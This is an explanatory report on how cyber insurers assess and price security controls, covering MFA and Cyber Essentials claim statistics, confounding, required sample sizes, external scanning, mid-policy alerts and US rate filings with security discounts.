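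Many claims don't involve stolen passwords. An attacker may exploit unpatched software or trick an accounts clerk into paying a false invoice. If 30% of claims began with a stolen login and MFA stopped 99% of those, total claims would fall by about 30%, and the signal strength would be 1.42. Marsh McLennan's 1.44 is therefore about what an almost perfect control would produce if it addressed a little under a third of claims. The same number could also come from other combinations, for example a weaker control against a more common kind of attack.

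*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) offers two more explanations. Firms may lose some of MFA's protection when they exempt awkward users and systems. Marsh's clients may also be large organizations that attract more capable attackers, including some who can hijack a phone number to intercept text codes. Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of security controls and real incidents and concluded that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. The most consistent predictors were how much of a firm's network is open to attack and how quickly the firm applies patches. Much of that evidence comes from outside scans.

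### Careful firms and attractive targets

Woods and Seymour found few studies that could show whether a control prevented incidents. Most studies compared firms that had the control with firms that did not, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. In one of their 18 studies, firms with MFA paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for firms without it. MFA does not help a firm rebuild its systems after an attack, so it is very unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, the firms with MFA were better run in general and also had a working recovery plan.

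Industry can produce a false signal too. Marsh McLennan reports an incident rate of 18.8% for education and 7.0% for manufacturing. It also reports that 74% of education organizations sent test phishing emails, against 91% of manufacturers. If these tests had no effect, then in a sample made up half of each industry, the "no" group would be mostly schools and universities, and its incident rate would be 15.8%, against 12.3% for the "yes" group. The tests would still have a signal strength of 1.28, which is higher than that of any single MFA question.

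Marsh McLennan's actual sample was more varied, so the distortion there was probably smaller. But the analysts tested each control separately, without adjusting for industry, size or the firm's other controls. They warned readers not to multiply the scores together, because firms that have one control tend to have others. They still used causal wording in places, describing a score above 1 as a sign that a control "decreases the probability" of an incident. The wording of the 2025 report was more careful, judging by the passages in Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*, where controls "correlated highly" with fewer incidents and monitoring capabilities "may play a crucial role".

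Confounding can also hide a real benefit. Woods and Seymour point out that banks and other financial firms invest in the best controls and still suffer many attacks, because criminals prefer them as targets. A comparison that mixed banks with garden centres could make good security look harmful, which may partly explain the MFA scores below 1.

Insurers' choices about whom to cover distort the comparison in the same direction. From 2019, firms missing one of Marsh's 12 key controls were increasingly at risk of finding no insurer. A firm without MFA that still found cover probably had something else in its favour, such as a strong security team or few valuable records. The weakest firms never appear in the claims data, so the data make firms without MFA look safer than they generally are.

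The measurements also go out of date as attackers adapt. Marsh McLennan's study covers incidents up to November 2021, and the company noted in its 2023 report that newer products had already superseded the endpoint software in its questionnaire. MFA's success gives criminals a reason to work around it, which is why it became worth asking whether logins are phishing-resistant.

An insurer could reduce some of these problems with a model that accounts for several controls at once, along with the firm's size and industry. The model would need far more claims than a comparison of two groups, and it could adjust only for recorded differences. A simpler approach is to assess the controls as a group. One survey in Woods and Seymour's review found that 80% of firms reported an attack in the past year, compared with 42% of firms with six easy measures, including MFA, current software and encryption.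 These figures don't show how much each measure contributes, but an insurer doesn't need to know that to rank applicants. This may be why the Lloyd's underwriters described earlier gave credit for a firm's security as a whole.

### The 92% figure for Cyber Essentials

British ministers often quote a much larger effect for the Cyber Essentials certificate. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 speech, a minister said that certified organizations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and that the government could now "prove" that the scheme worked. Having 92% fewer claims corresponds to a signal strength of 12.5, more than twice Marsh McLennan's score for hardening.

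The figure has grown quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency behind the scheme, has published three versions in its yearly reviews:

| Review | Claim | Source and population given |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% less likely to need to claim | Certified small and medium-sized firms |
| 2023 | 80% fewer claims | "Insurers' data" |
| 2024 | 92% less likely to claim | "Research from insurers" |

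The 60% figure comes from NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022), the 80% from its *Annual Review 2023* (2023) and the 92% from its *Annual Review 2024* (2024). None of these passages names an insurer or gives the number of policies. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, has the fullest description of the method, for the 80% figure. That figure is based on claims from 2022 and compares certified organizations with others that held the same insurance policy but no certificate.

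Holding the policy constant helps, since a broad policy produces more claims than a narrow one, but it does not account for differences between firms that seek a certificate and firms that do not. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts certificate holders at just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations, or less than 1%. A group that small and self-selected is unlikely to resemble the rest. In Pye Tait Consulting's surveys, certificate holders rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for organizations that had never held a certificate. The consultants acknowledged that certified firms may have been predisposed to good security anyway. The NCSC's customer survey suggests the same, because only around 40% of sole traders and small firms were implementing the controls for the first time.

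Free insurance may also help explain the low claim rate. A certified organization with a turnover under £20 million can opt into £25,000 of free cyber cover, and 55% of the certificate holders whom Pye Tait Consulting surveyed had done so. Some said they valued it as a layer on top of their existing insurance. If such a firm claims for a small incident on the free policy, its main insurer may never hear of it, which would lower the recorded claim rate without preventing any incidents. Whether this affected the 80% or the 92% depends on which insurers' policies went into the figures.

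The government could not check the 92% figure itself. In a parliamentary answer from December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said it held no data on whether certified organizations had reported an incident in the past year, and then cited the 92%. According to an older answer on Parallel Parliament, the government had no figures on payouts under the free policy either. In a 2026 campaign, the UK government attributed the 92% to "last year", although the NCSC had published the same number in 2024. Either two years produced the same result or the government was still using the old one.

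Better evidence for the scheme comes from a case where firms did not decide on their own to seek certification. St James's Place, a British wealth management company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, the version with an outside technical audit. According to the NCSC, security incidents across the network fell by about 80%. Because the whole network was asked, this drop is less likely to reflect careful firms volunteering. However, there is no comparison with similar businesses over the same period, and incident counts can change when a company changes how it records them.

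An often-quoted laboratory study is weaker evidence. Researchers tested Cyber Essentials against 200 randomly chosen software flaws on four imaginary company networks, and the controls wholly or partly dealt with 98.5% of the flaws that could have affected those companies. Woods and Seymour object that the study assumed firms would install patches on time, which they often don't, and that real attackers don't choose flaws at random.

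Cyber Essentials probably does prevent some claims. Firewalls, patches and access controls stop some attacks, and selection alone is unlikely to explain a claim rate that is at least 60% lower. But an insurer could not responsibly price in a 92% lower expected loss for any firm that obtained the certificate next month.

### Sorting firms and changing them

If an insurer offers a discount for MFA only to match prices to risk, a correlation between MFA and lower claims is enough. Firms with MFA may have lower claims because MFA stops attacks or because careful firms are more likely to have it, and in both cases the insurer can charge them less without losing money. If the discount is also meant to persuade firms to adopt MFA, the insurer needs to know how many claims MFA itself prevents.

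Suppose that the invented firm from the first section, which has a 2% chance of a claim and an expected loss of $8,000, has no MFA, and that similar firms with MFA have a claim rate of 1.39%. These rates are illustrative, chosen so that their ratio matches Marsh McLennan's score of 1.44. The expected loss of the firms with MFA is about $5,560, or 31% less. That is the largest reduction in expected loss that the evidence could justify, and it assumes that claims cost the same in both groups. Because expected loss is half of this firm's premium, the premium would fall by about 15%.

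What happens when the firm installs MFA to earn the discount depends on what caused the gap:

- If MFA causes the whole difference, the firm's claim rate falls to 1.39%. The insurer gives up $2,440 in premium and saves $2,440 in expected claims.
- If MFA causes half of it, the rate falls to about 1.7%. The insurer saves $1,220 and loses the other $1,220 a year.
- If careful firms merely tend to have MFA, the rate stays at 2%. The insurer has cut its price by $2,440 for nothing.

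A correlation can also weaken because insurers use it. Once firms know that MFA lowers their premium or determines whether they can get cover, careless firms install it too, and the firms that report having it come to resemble the whole market. This may explain part of the decline in MFA's value as a signal by 2025. If MFA works, its wider adoption benefits society, even though asking about it becomes less useful to underwriters.

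Marsh McLennan's score is a reasonable ground for looking more closely at an applicant without MFA, but a poor one for promising every firm that adopts MFA a 31% reduction in its expected loss. Woods and Seymour found no evidence that would support government mandates for specific controls. They do consider correlation a reliable guide, though, where several studies agree and engineers understand why a control should work, and patching meets that standard better than MFA does.

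### How many firms a test needs

Even to establish the correlation, an insurer needs many firms, because claims are rare. Statisticians commonly design a test so that it has a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. For two groups of equal size with claim rates p₁ and p₂, the number of firms needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

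With rates of 2% and 1.39%, the sum in the brackets is 0.0333 and the squared difference is 0.0000372, which gives about 7,000 firms in each group, or 14,000 in all, followed for a year.

With 7,000 firms in each group, the insurer would expect 140 claims from firms without MFA and 97 from firms with it. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 15 by chance, so a gap of 43 would be unlikely to arise from chance alone. With 1,000 firms in each group, the insurer would expect 20 claims and 14. Chance typically changes that difference by about 6, which is as large as the expected gap, so the insurer could easily see no gap or one in the wrong direction.

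A small insurer could pool several years of data, but by the fourth year it would be mixing responses to different kinds of attack. A worse problem is that almost every firm now has MFA, and insurers' insistence on it has made its effect much harder to measure. If 95% of an insurer's clients have MFA, it needs about 86,000 clients, instead of 14,000, to have enough without it.

Detecting smaller differences takes even larger samples. Marsh's 9% advantage for phishing-resistant MFA is much smaller than the 31% gap. Detecting it reliably would take around 17,500 firms in each group at the 2023 study's 9.6% incident rate, and around 91,000 at a 2% claim rate. Marsh McLennan had thousands of organizations in total. The 9% may still be right, and it fits what Meyer and colleagues found about different kinds of MFA, but an underwriter should treat it as tentative.

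The best evidence would come from a randomised trial in which an insurer offered free help with MFA to a random half of its clients without it, then compared the two halves' claims. Woods and Seymour found no such trial for any control, likely in part because it would have to be so large. Some firms would ignore the offer, and the insurer would have to count them with the rest to keep the comparison fair. If only a third accepted, the gap between the halves would shrink to a third of what it would be if all accepted, and the trial would need about 70,000 firms in each half. Few insurers have that many clients without MFA, and an insurer that did run the trial would pay for results its competitors could also use.

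### The records that insurers lack

Larger samples would not help much unless the insurer knew how each attack succeeded. When a firm with MFA makes a claim, the insurer needs to know whether the attacker got past MFA, used an account that lacked it, or came in through a software flaw. The investigators who examine the firm's systems after the attack usually report this.

In the United States, the insurer may never see the incident report. A firm that expects lawsuits after a breach can have its lawyers hire the investigators, so that the findings are covered by legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with a lawyer out of court. Sharing the report more widely could weaken that protection, and Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods pointed in 2023 to lawyers who withhold incident reports for this reason. Without the report, an insurer knows that a claim happened and what it cost, but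 not which control failed. It can compare claim rates between firms that said they use MFA and firms that said they don't, but it can't check whether MFA was relevant to the claims it paid.

The US Department of Homeland Security treated the problem mainly as a shortage of shared data in its 2012 workshop and the working group that followed. Woods and Seymour think that was only partly right. By the time they wrote, brokers such as Marsh had pooled claims from many insurers without any law requiring it, and two insurers less than eight years old, Coalition and At-Bay, had published statistics from their own claims. They suggest that traditional insurers either lacked the expertise to collect data about controls or kept what they learned to themselves. Companies with something to sell now produce most of this evidence. Of the 18 studies in the review, 11 came from industry. None of those 11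 had gone through ordinary academic peer review, and many omitted details of their methods.

Woods and Seymour would like governments to publish more incident data. A 2022 US law on reporting incidents at critical infrastructure gives the authorities a chance to release sanitized records, although too much detail could expose victims to further attacks. One academic's collection of press reports about ransomware has already led to several studies. A public list of incidents would show how attackers got in, but it would not be enough to calculate a control's signal strength. Researchers would also need to know which controls were in place at firms that had no incident, and incident reports don't cover those firms.

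## Scanning applicants from outside

An insurer can check some of an applicant's security without relying on the applicant's word. A firm's website, mail servers and remote login page face the internet, so anyone can connect to them and see how they respond. An external scan automates this. It needs no help from the applicant and costs little, so it suits small firms whose premiums are too low to cover a meeting or an audit. In *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a presentation to American insurance regulators, Seymour and Woods (2024) trace the spread of scanning among insurers to the wave of ransomware.

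### What a scan collects

The scanner starts with the firm's web address and works out which servers belong to it. It then tries to connect to each server's ports, the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections. An open port means a service is running there, and its reply often includes the software's name and version. The scanner checks that name and version against public lists of known flaws. It doesn't try to break in, so a match means only that a flaw is probably present.

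Insurers look mainly for these things:

- Remote desktop services, which let a person operate an office computer from elsewhere. If one faces the internet, an attacker may need only a stolen password to use it.
- Devices for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the office network. Some firms run their own VPN device and must patch it themselves, while others use a cloud service.
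- Software with known flaws that the firm hasn't patched, or that its maker no longer supports.
- Email settings. A firm can publish a list of the computers allowed to send email in its name, which makes its messages harder to forge.

Security-rating companies repeat such scans and condense the results into a score. Repeated scans let them measure how quickly a firm fixes its flaws, while a form gives only the firm's own claim. One such company, Bitsight, also looks for signs of infection, such as a firm's computers sending spam. It says that insurers who write more than half of the world's cyber premiums use its data.

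An insurer can use scan results to decide whether to offer cover and at what price, and can keep scanning after the policy starts. Coalition, an American insurer that built its business around scanning, does both.

### Studies that link scans to claims

In October 2022 Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organizations with the attacks that its clients had reported to insurers between 2018 and 2021. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, which Bitsight published, lists 14 measures that correlated with incidents. Bitsight's overall rating ranked first, patching speed second, and out-of-date software on desktop computers third. Marsh McLennan did the analysis without giving Bitsight access to its claims data.

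The published list ranks the measures but doesn't give their strength. In a sample that large, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so a measure's place on the list doesn't show that it is useful for pricing. Some of the measures are also symptoms of a breach, which an insurer would want to know about but which is different from having weak defences. A firm whose computers send spam, for example, has probably already let an attacker in.

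Other analyses also ranked patching speed highly. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a second Marsh McLennan study, which used scans from Bitsight's competitor SecurityScorecard and again ranked patching speed second, this time out of seven measures. In 2022, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that patching speed predicted claims better than any other technical measure, though not as well as a firm's revenue did. The agreement is encouraging, but two of the three analyses used Marsh McLennan's incident records, so they are not fully independent.

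Coalition and At-Bay can compare scans of their clients with the claims they pay. The older figures in the table come from Seymour and Woods. At-Bay's 2025 figures come from its own announcement and from TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools could still leave you at risk of attack*. Coalition's current figures come from Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026).

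| Insurer and year of its report | What the firm has | Times as likely | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, 2023 | Software its maker no longer supports | 3.7 | Claim | Seymour and Woods |
| Coalition, 2023 | Exposed Fortinet device | 3 | Claim | Seymour and Woods |
| Coalition, 2024 | Exposed remote desktop | 2.5 | Claim | Seymour and Woods |
| Coalition, 2024 | Exposed Cisco ASA device | 4.7 | Claim | Seymour and Woods |
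| At-Bay, 2024 | Self-managed Cisco or Citrix VPN | 11 | Claim | Seymour and Woods |
| At-Bay, 2025 | Any self-managed VPN | Nearly 4 | Ransomware | At-Bay |
| At-Bay, 2025 | Cisco or Citrix VPN | 6.8 | Ransomware | TechRadar |
| Coalition, 2026 | Exposed VPN login page | 3 to 4 | Incident | Help Net Security |
| Coalition, 2026 | Exposed remote desktop | 3 to 8 | Claim | Help Net Security |

Fortinet, Cisco and Citrix make devices that sit at the edge of a firm's network and often provide its VPN. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because their outcomes and comparison groups differ. At-Bay, for example, compared firms with a self-managed VPN against firms with a cloud VPN or none. All the ratios are larger than Marsh McLennan's 1.44 for MFA, and Seymour and Woods call the effects for edge devices the largest in the research they reviewed.

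Even at these ratios, most exposed firms make no claim in a given year. Coalition's overall claim frequency in 2025 was 1.54%. If one in 20 clients exposed a remote desktop, and those clients were three times as likely to claim as the rest, each would have about a 4.2% chance of a claim that year.

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of ransomware attacks that began through a VPN, among cases where investigators identified how the attacker got in. It was 38% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. Coalition's equivalent figure for 2025 was 59%. An underwriter can't turn such shares into prices without knowing how many clients have the device. For example, one in three of At-Bay's ransomware claims began with a SonicWall device. If 10% of At-Bay's clients owned one, they were about 4.5 times as likely as the others to have a ransomware claim. If 30% did, they were only 1.2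 times as likely. The report doesn't give the percentage of clients who owned one.

### Why firms with exposed devices claim more often

At-Bay has strong evidence that the devices themselves let attackers in. The ransomware group Akira was behind more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, and 86% of Akira's attacks hit firms that had a SonicWall device. Ransomware attackers often spend days or weeks inside a network, but many of these attacks took hours or minutes. At-Bay inferred that Akira was seeking out SonicWall owners to attack. It had not previously seen strong evidence that criminals targeted particular makes. In the second half of the year, Akira pushed At-Bay's ransomware frequency up by 53%, while attacks by all other groups combined were about as frequent as in the first half.

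An exposed device can also be a sign of a neglected network. At-Bay reported in 2023 that firms running their own Microsoft Exchange email server had a claim frequency of 0.19%, against 0.14% for firms using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for those using Google's. The cloud provider patches its own servers, which probably explains some of the difference. Seymour and Woods also point out that firms that haven't moved to the cloud usually have a reason, such as old systems that are hard to replace, and those systems may cause claims.

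Firm size is another possible explanation. In At-Bay's 2025 figures, clients with revenues of $100 million to $500 million claimed 6.7 times as often as those below $25 million. Large firms also have more equipment to expose. Suppose an insurer has 900 small clients with a 1% claim rate and 100 large ones with a 6% rate. If 10% of the small firms and 40% of the large ones expose a remote desktop, exposed firms would claim 1.9 times as often as the others, even if exposure had no effect on claims.

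*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites a study of companies that host other people's websites. A company's size, measured by the number of addresses and domains it managed, explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security measures explained only another 3%. Hosting companies are unusual, and network abuse differs from an insurance claim, but the result is a reason to be suspicious of a ratio that isn't adjusted for size.

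Seymour and Woods also suggest that criminals may attack certain VPN brands because many firms use them, much as there is more malware for Windows than for Macs. If so, a firm that switched to a less common brand would be safer only until attackers began targeting that brand.

The riskiest brands do seem to change. At-Bay singled out Cisco and Citrix in its 2024 and 2025 reports. In its 2026 report, SonicWall accounts for 55% of ransomware attacks through remote access and Fortinet for 17%, while Cisco and Citrix are not named and can be at most part of the 22% under "other". Insurers' own decisions may have contributed. Seymour and Woods warn that an insurer that finds a device risky turns away the device's worst owners, who then drop out of later claims data, just as the weakest firms without MFA do.

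As with MFA, the cause matters little when an insurer is matching prices to risk, but it matters a great deal when the insurer is advising a client to replace a device. At-Bay itself warns against focusing on one brand, because the weaknesses that Akira exploited aren't unique to SonicWall.

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell ratings, and Coalition and At-Bay sell insurance based on scans. Seymour works for Coalition, and Woods has since written for its blog. Woods and Seymour argue that the findings are nonetheless surprisingly uncommercial, because they favour patching promptly and closing unused services, which nobody can sell as a packaged product. This is a fair point about the studies they reviewed, but it applies less well to At-Bay's 2026 report, which repeatedly recommends a type of monitoring service that At-Bay sells.

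The two insurers' results for 2025 also differ widely. Both recorded more claims, but At-Bay's average claim rose to a record $221,000 while Coalition's fell 19% to $116,000. The average ransomware claim rose 16% to $508,000 at At-Bay and fell 19% to $262,000 at Coalition. Different clients, policy terms and accounting could all explain the gap, so a third insurer would take a considerable risk by using either company's figures.

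### What scans miss

A scan covers outward-facing systems, and much of what determines a claim happens elsewhere. Woods and Seymour describe a choice between good data about part of the network, from scans, and poor data about all of it, from questionnaires. They also warn that researchers have mostly studied controls that are easy to see from outside, so a lack of evidence for an internal control doesn't mean it is ineffective.

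A scan can find a VPN login page, but it generally can't show whether every account behind the page requires MFA or whether a forgotten one still accepts a password alone. In one attack that At-Bay describes, the intruders got in with a stolen VPN password and began probing 126 computers.

An outside scan also can't detect backups, and having them isn't enough. One study in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* found no difference in how often firms with and without backups paid ransoms, but firms that were able to recover paid in 65% of cases, against 84% for those that weren't. Shelley Ma, who leads incident response at Coalition's investigation company, told Help Net Security that firms should regularly run full test restores onto clean equipment. An insurer can learn whether they do so only by asking or by inspecting their systems from inside.

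The most common claims often have little to do with exposed servers. In 2025, fraudulent payments and break-ins to business email accounts made up 58% of Coalition's claims. A firm can prevent many false payments by having a second person approve transfers and by phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details, but a scan can't show whether employees take these steps. Among At-Bay's claims, 14% began with an attack on a client's supplier or customer.

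Scans also make mistakes about what they cover. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, released an urgent fix for two critical flaws. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), many firms then struggled to confirm that they were safe. Some servers hide their version number, so a scan can miss a vulnerable one. Some suppliers add the fix to an older version, which can make a safe server look vulnerable. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 said that teams relying on external scans "got misleading answers in both directions". An insurer could easily refuse a safe client because of such a scan.

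### Alerts during the policy

Insurers that keep scanning can warn a client about a new flaw in the middle of a policy year. At Coalition this works roughly as follows:

1. Its security team learns of a flaw that attackers are exploiting or are about to exploit.
2. The team searches its scan results for every policyholder with the affected software.
3. It sends those firms an alert.

In 2026 Coalition warned clients about flaws in the website software WordPress on 17 July and about the PHP flaws on 21 October, the day the fix came out. It sends few such alerts. According to Coalition's *Boundary Devices and Plugins Prompt Timely Remediation*, the main American database added more than 48,000 flaws in 2025, and attackers exploited about 1% of them. A small firm warned about every flaw would soon stop reading the warnings. Small firms are also the most likely to need help, and in one recent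 batch of alerts 56% of the firms Coalition notified had fewer than 25 employees.

There is little evidence that firms act on the alerts. In 2023 Coalition reported that clients with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim. This is consistent with alerts helping, but firms that fix flaws promptly are probably careful in other ways and might have fixed the flaw without an alert. An alert's effect would be especially hard to isolate for the WordPress flaws. According to Coalition's *WP2Shell Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), WordPress turned on forced updates for affected sites, so many would have received the fix even if nobody had opened the email. Coalition also finds that attackers return to old flaws to catch firms that never patched.

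An insurer could measure this cheaply by scanning the notified firms again a week later and publishing the share that had fixed the flaw. To learn whether the alert prompted the fixes, it would also need to scan similar firms that got no alert, such as those insured elsewhere, and compare the shares.

Some insurers go further and watch a client's network from inside. At-Bay sells managed detection and response, a service in which specialists monitor a firm's computers around the clock. At-Bay reports that none of the service's customers made an Akira claim in 2025, and that every firm Akira attacked but failed to encrypt had this type of monitoring. However, 60% of Akira's victims had leading endpoint detection software. It makes sense that somebody has to respond to the software's warnings, particularly as two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends. But At-Bay doesn't say how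 many customers the service has, or how many firms with round-the-clock monitoring Akira did encrypt, so a reader can't calculate how much the service lowers the risk.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of cybersecurity at the technology company Version 1, reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, though the simulation had no active defenders. According to a project the article cites, the time attackers take to exploit a flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 20 hours in 2026.

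If that figure is even roughly right, a scan done only at quotation is less useful. A firm that looked safe in January could be exposed by a flaw published in March and exploited the next day. Patching within seven days, which Marsh McLennan counted as good practice in its questionnaire study, would often be too slow.

The clearest change among insurers is a move towards continuous monitoring. Hinton (2026), in *A Carrier Built The Thing Vendors Have Been Selling*, counted at least six proposals between March and September for building it into underwriting, all from companies pitching to insurers. On 17 September Mosaic Insurance launched its own system, HALO, for small and medium-sized firms. It quotes and issues straightforward policies in minutes, passes unusual cases to underwriters, and keeps running after the policy starts. It also shows the insurer where risks accumulate across its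 clients, which matters more if one new flaw can lead to attacks on all of them within a day. It is hard to say how much of this is a response to AI, because Coalition was already monitoring all its policyholders in 2024.

*One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the scanning company Black Kite scanned 18,160 suppliers of AI services and flagged a critical unpatched flaw at one in three. Some cyber insurers use Black Kite's data to decide whether to offer cover. Black Kite's research chief calls each flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". The article also describes an attack that scanning would probably have missed. In March, attackers released a tampered version of LiteLLM, a free AI tool, which was available for only 40 minutes. The data company Mercor installed it and later reported a breach.

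Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, noted on 6 October that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper, even though JPMorgan's chief executive was alarmed about Mythos. Some insurers think the alarm is excessive. Jim Williamson, an insurance chief executive interviewed by Sclafane (2026) in *Mythos Myths*, blamed the media for exaggerating and thought that defenders had the advantage.

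The PHP flaws were an early test of both views. Researchers had found them with an AI model's help, although a person decided where to look, and attackers were trying to exploit them within hours of the fix. On 2 November Coalition reported that claims had not yet arrived in large numbers and said it expected them to lag the attacks by weeks. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro counted millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Most of those involved Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, which a scan can detect without relying on a version number.

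## How much a control lowers the premium

After questioning and scanning a firm, an insurer sets a price based on what it learned. Insurers seldom explain how they do this, but in the United States many must file their formulas with state regulators, and researchers have read hundreds of these filings.

### What insurers file with the states

American states regulate insurance, and their laws forbid rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Rates are unfairly discriminatory if the price differences between firms don't match the differences in their risk. An insurer that offers a discount for a control should therefore be able to explain why firms with that control are safer.

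For each new product, the insurer files the policy wording, the application form and a rate schedule, which contains the formula and tables for calculating the premium. Anyone can read these documents in an online system that the NAIC, the regulators' association, set up in the 1990s. The system doesn't cover the whole market, because insurers can avoid some state rules by selling surplus-lines cover, and they may sell a sizeable part of American cyber insurance that way.

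### One premium, step by step

The more detailed formulas start with a base rate that depends on the firm's revenue and multiply it by a series of factors:

Premium = base rate × industry × limit × deductible × claims history × security

A factor of 1 leaves the price unchanged, 0.95 cuts it by 5%, and 1.2 raises it by 20%. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the deductible is the part of a loss the firm pays itself.

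*The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) applies one insurer's filed rates to a retailer with $50 million in revenue. The first four rows of the table follow that example. The last two add an invented claims-history factor for a firm with no past claims and the lowest security factor that Woods commonly found in other filings.

| Step | Factor | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for revenue of $50 million to $100 million | | $5,225 |
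| Industry: retail | 1 | $5,225 |
| Limit: $1 million | 1 | $5,225 |
| Deductible: $25,000 | 0.95 | $4,964 |
| Claims history: none | 1 | $4,964 |
| Security: best rating | 0.75 | $3,723 |

With the worst security rating, a factor of 1.25, the retailer would pay $6,205. Other features of the firm can affect the premium more. If its revenue were slightly below $50 million, its base rate would be $3,502, a third lower, which would save it more than a perfect security rating. If it belonged to the riskiest class of industry instead of the second-safest, its premium would almost double. Such large adjustments for size are reasonable, given how well revenue predicted claims in Gallagher Re's analysis.

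Multiplying the premium by a security factor is simple but crude, because it lowers the price of everything in the policy, including cover for losses that the control doesn't affect. For example, a firm that earns a discount for MFA also pays less for cover against the loss of an unencrypted laptop.

### How many formulas count security

Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, collected 235 filings dated 2007 to 2017 from New York, Pennsylvania and California. Not every filing contained every document, and the team found 69 different rate schedules, which they sorted into four types.

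| Type of formula | Number | What the price depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 15 | Nothing about the firm |
| Flat rate with hazard groups | 4 | A broad class of risk |
| Base rate | 11 | Size, industry, limit, deductible and similar factors |
| Base rate with security questions | 39 | The same, plus the firm's security |

The first three types ignore security and make up 30 of the 69 schedules, or 43%. (Woods and Moore, citing the same study, put the share at 45%.) This is a share of formulas, not of policies sold, so the share of policies priced without regard to security could be higher or lower.

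Insurers aimed their flat rates at small businesses. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a slide presentation by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, gives an example for cover against computer attacks. The insurer put the yearly chance of a claim at 0.20% and the average cost of a claim at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It set the premium at $153, leaving 35% of it for profit. A 25% discount on that policy would be worth $38, and a phone call to check one answer could easily cost the insurer more than that.

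Formulas that did count security sometimes rewarded paperwork. One Californian insurer asked whether the applicant had a written information security policy and whether it reviewed and updated the policy at least once a year. Applicants who answered yes to both got a factor between 0.80 and 0.90, those with one yes got 0.95 to 1.05, and those with none got 1.10 to 1.20. On the retailer's $4,964, going from the middle of the worst band to the middle of the best would save about $1,490 a year. The firm could get this saving by writing a policy and reviewing and updating it every year, without changing how it protects its systems.

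The bands also gave the underwriter some discretion. Two firms with the same two yes answers could get factors of 0.80 and 0.90, so one would pay 12.5% more than the other. Discounts can also compound. Another Californian formula had separate factors for security infrastructure, governance and payment-card controls, among others. Two factors of 0.80 in the same formula would give a combined discount of 36%.

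### Where the factors came from

In 56 of the 235 filings, the insurer explained its prices to the regulator. Many insurers admitted that they had little reliable data. Romanosky and colleagues found that they set prices in five other ways: using outside sources, estimating or guessing, looking at competitors, relying on their underwriters' experience, and adapting prices from other kinds of insurance.

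Several insurers based their rates on those of their competitors, which the slide presentation describes as using "someone else's guess." One insurer took the frequency of attacks from two surveys, including a 2011 survey of computer crime, and some of its repair costs from a 2003 article in a business journal. Another had received no claims in three years. A third estimated how losses would grow from ten years of claims in fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, such as pension trustees.

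The 2019 article is less critical of copying, because insurance professionals told the research team that it was common and appropriate. A new insurer with no claims of its own has few better options, and a competitor's price may reflect some real claims experience. Regulators also tried to improve the estimates. One state examiner told an insurer to keep separate loss statistics for its cyber product and to review its rates every year.

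None of this explains how an insurer would set the discount for a particular control. The insurers had few claims to study and could hardly have calculated one, so the security factors in these filings were probably underwriters' judgements.

### Discounts of up to 25%

For his thesis, Woods extracted 26 detailed rate schedules from 131 Californian filings, leaving out flat rates and products for single industries. His sample probably overlaps with that of Romanosky and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent. Underwriters could set many of the adjustments for a firm's characteristics at their discretion, often as a multiplier between 0.75 and 1.25. For security, this means a discount or surcharge of up to 25%.

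Woods contrasts two filings. One gave the underwriter fairly objective rules, with ten questions worth about 5% each, and an applicant needed ten good answers to get the full 25% discount. The other relied heavily on the underwriter's own view of the applicant's security. Woods could not calculate an average discount for any control because each insurer defined its categories differently. For example, one insurer adjusted for "privacy controls" and another for "encryption", and the overlap between them was unclear.

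Under the ten-question filing, a firm that adopts one more control earns a fifth of the headline discount, which would be about $248 a year for the retailer. The evidence supports a discount of roughly this size. Marsh McLennan's score for MFA would justify a cut of about 15% at most.

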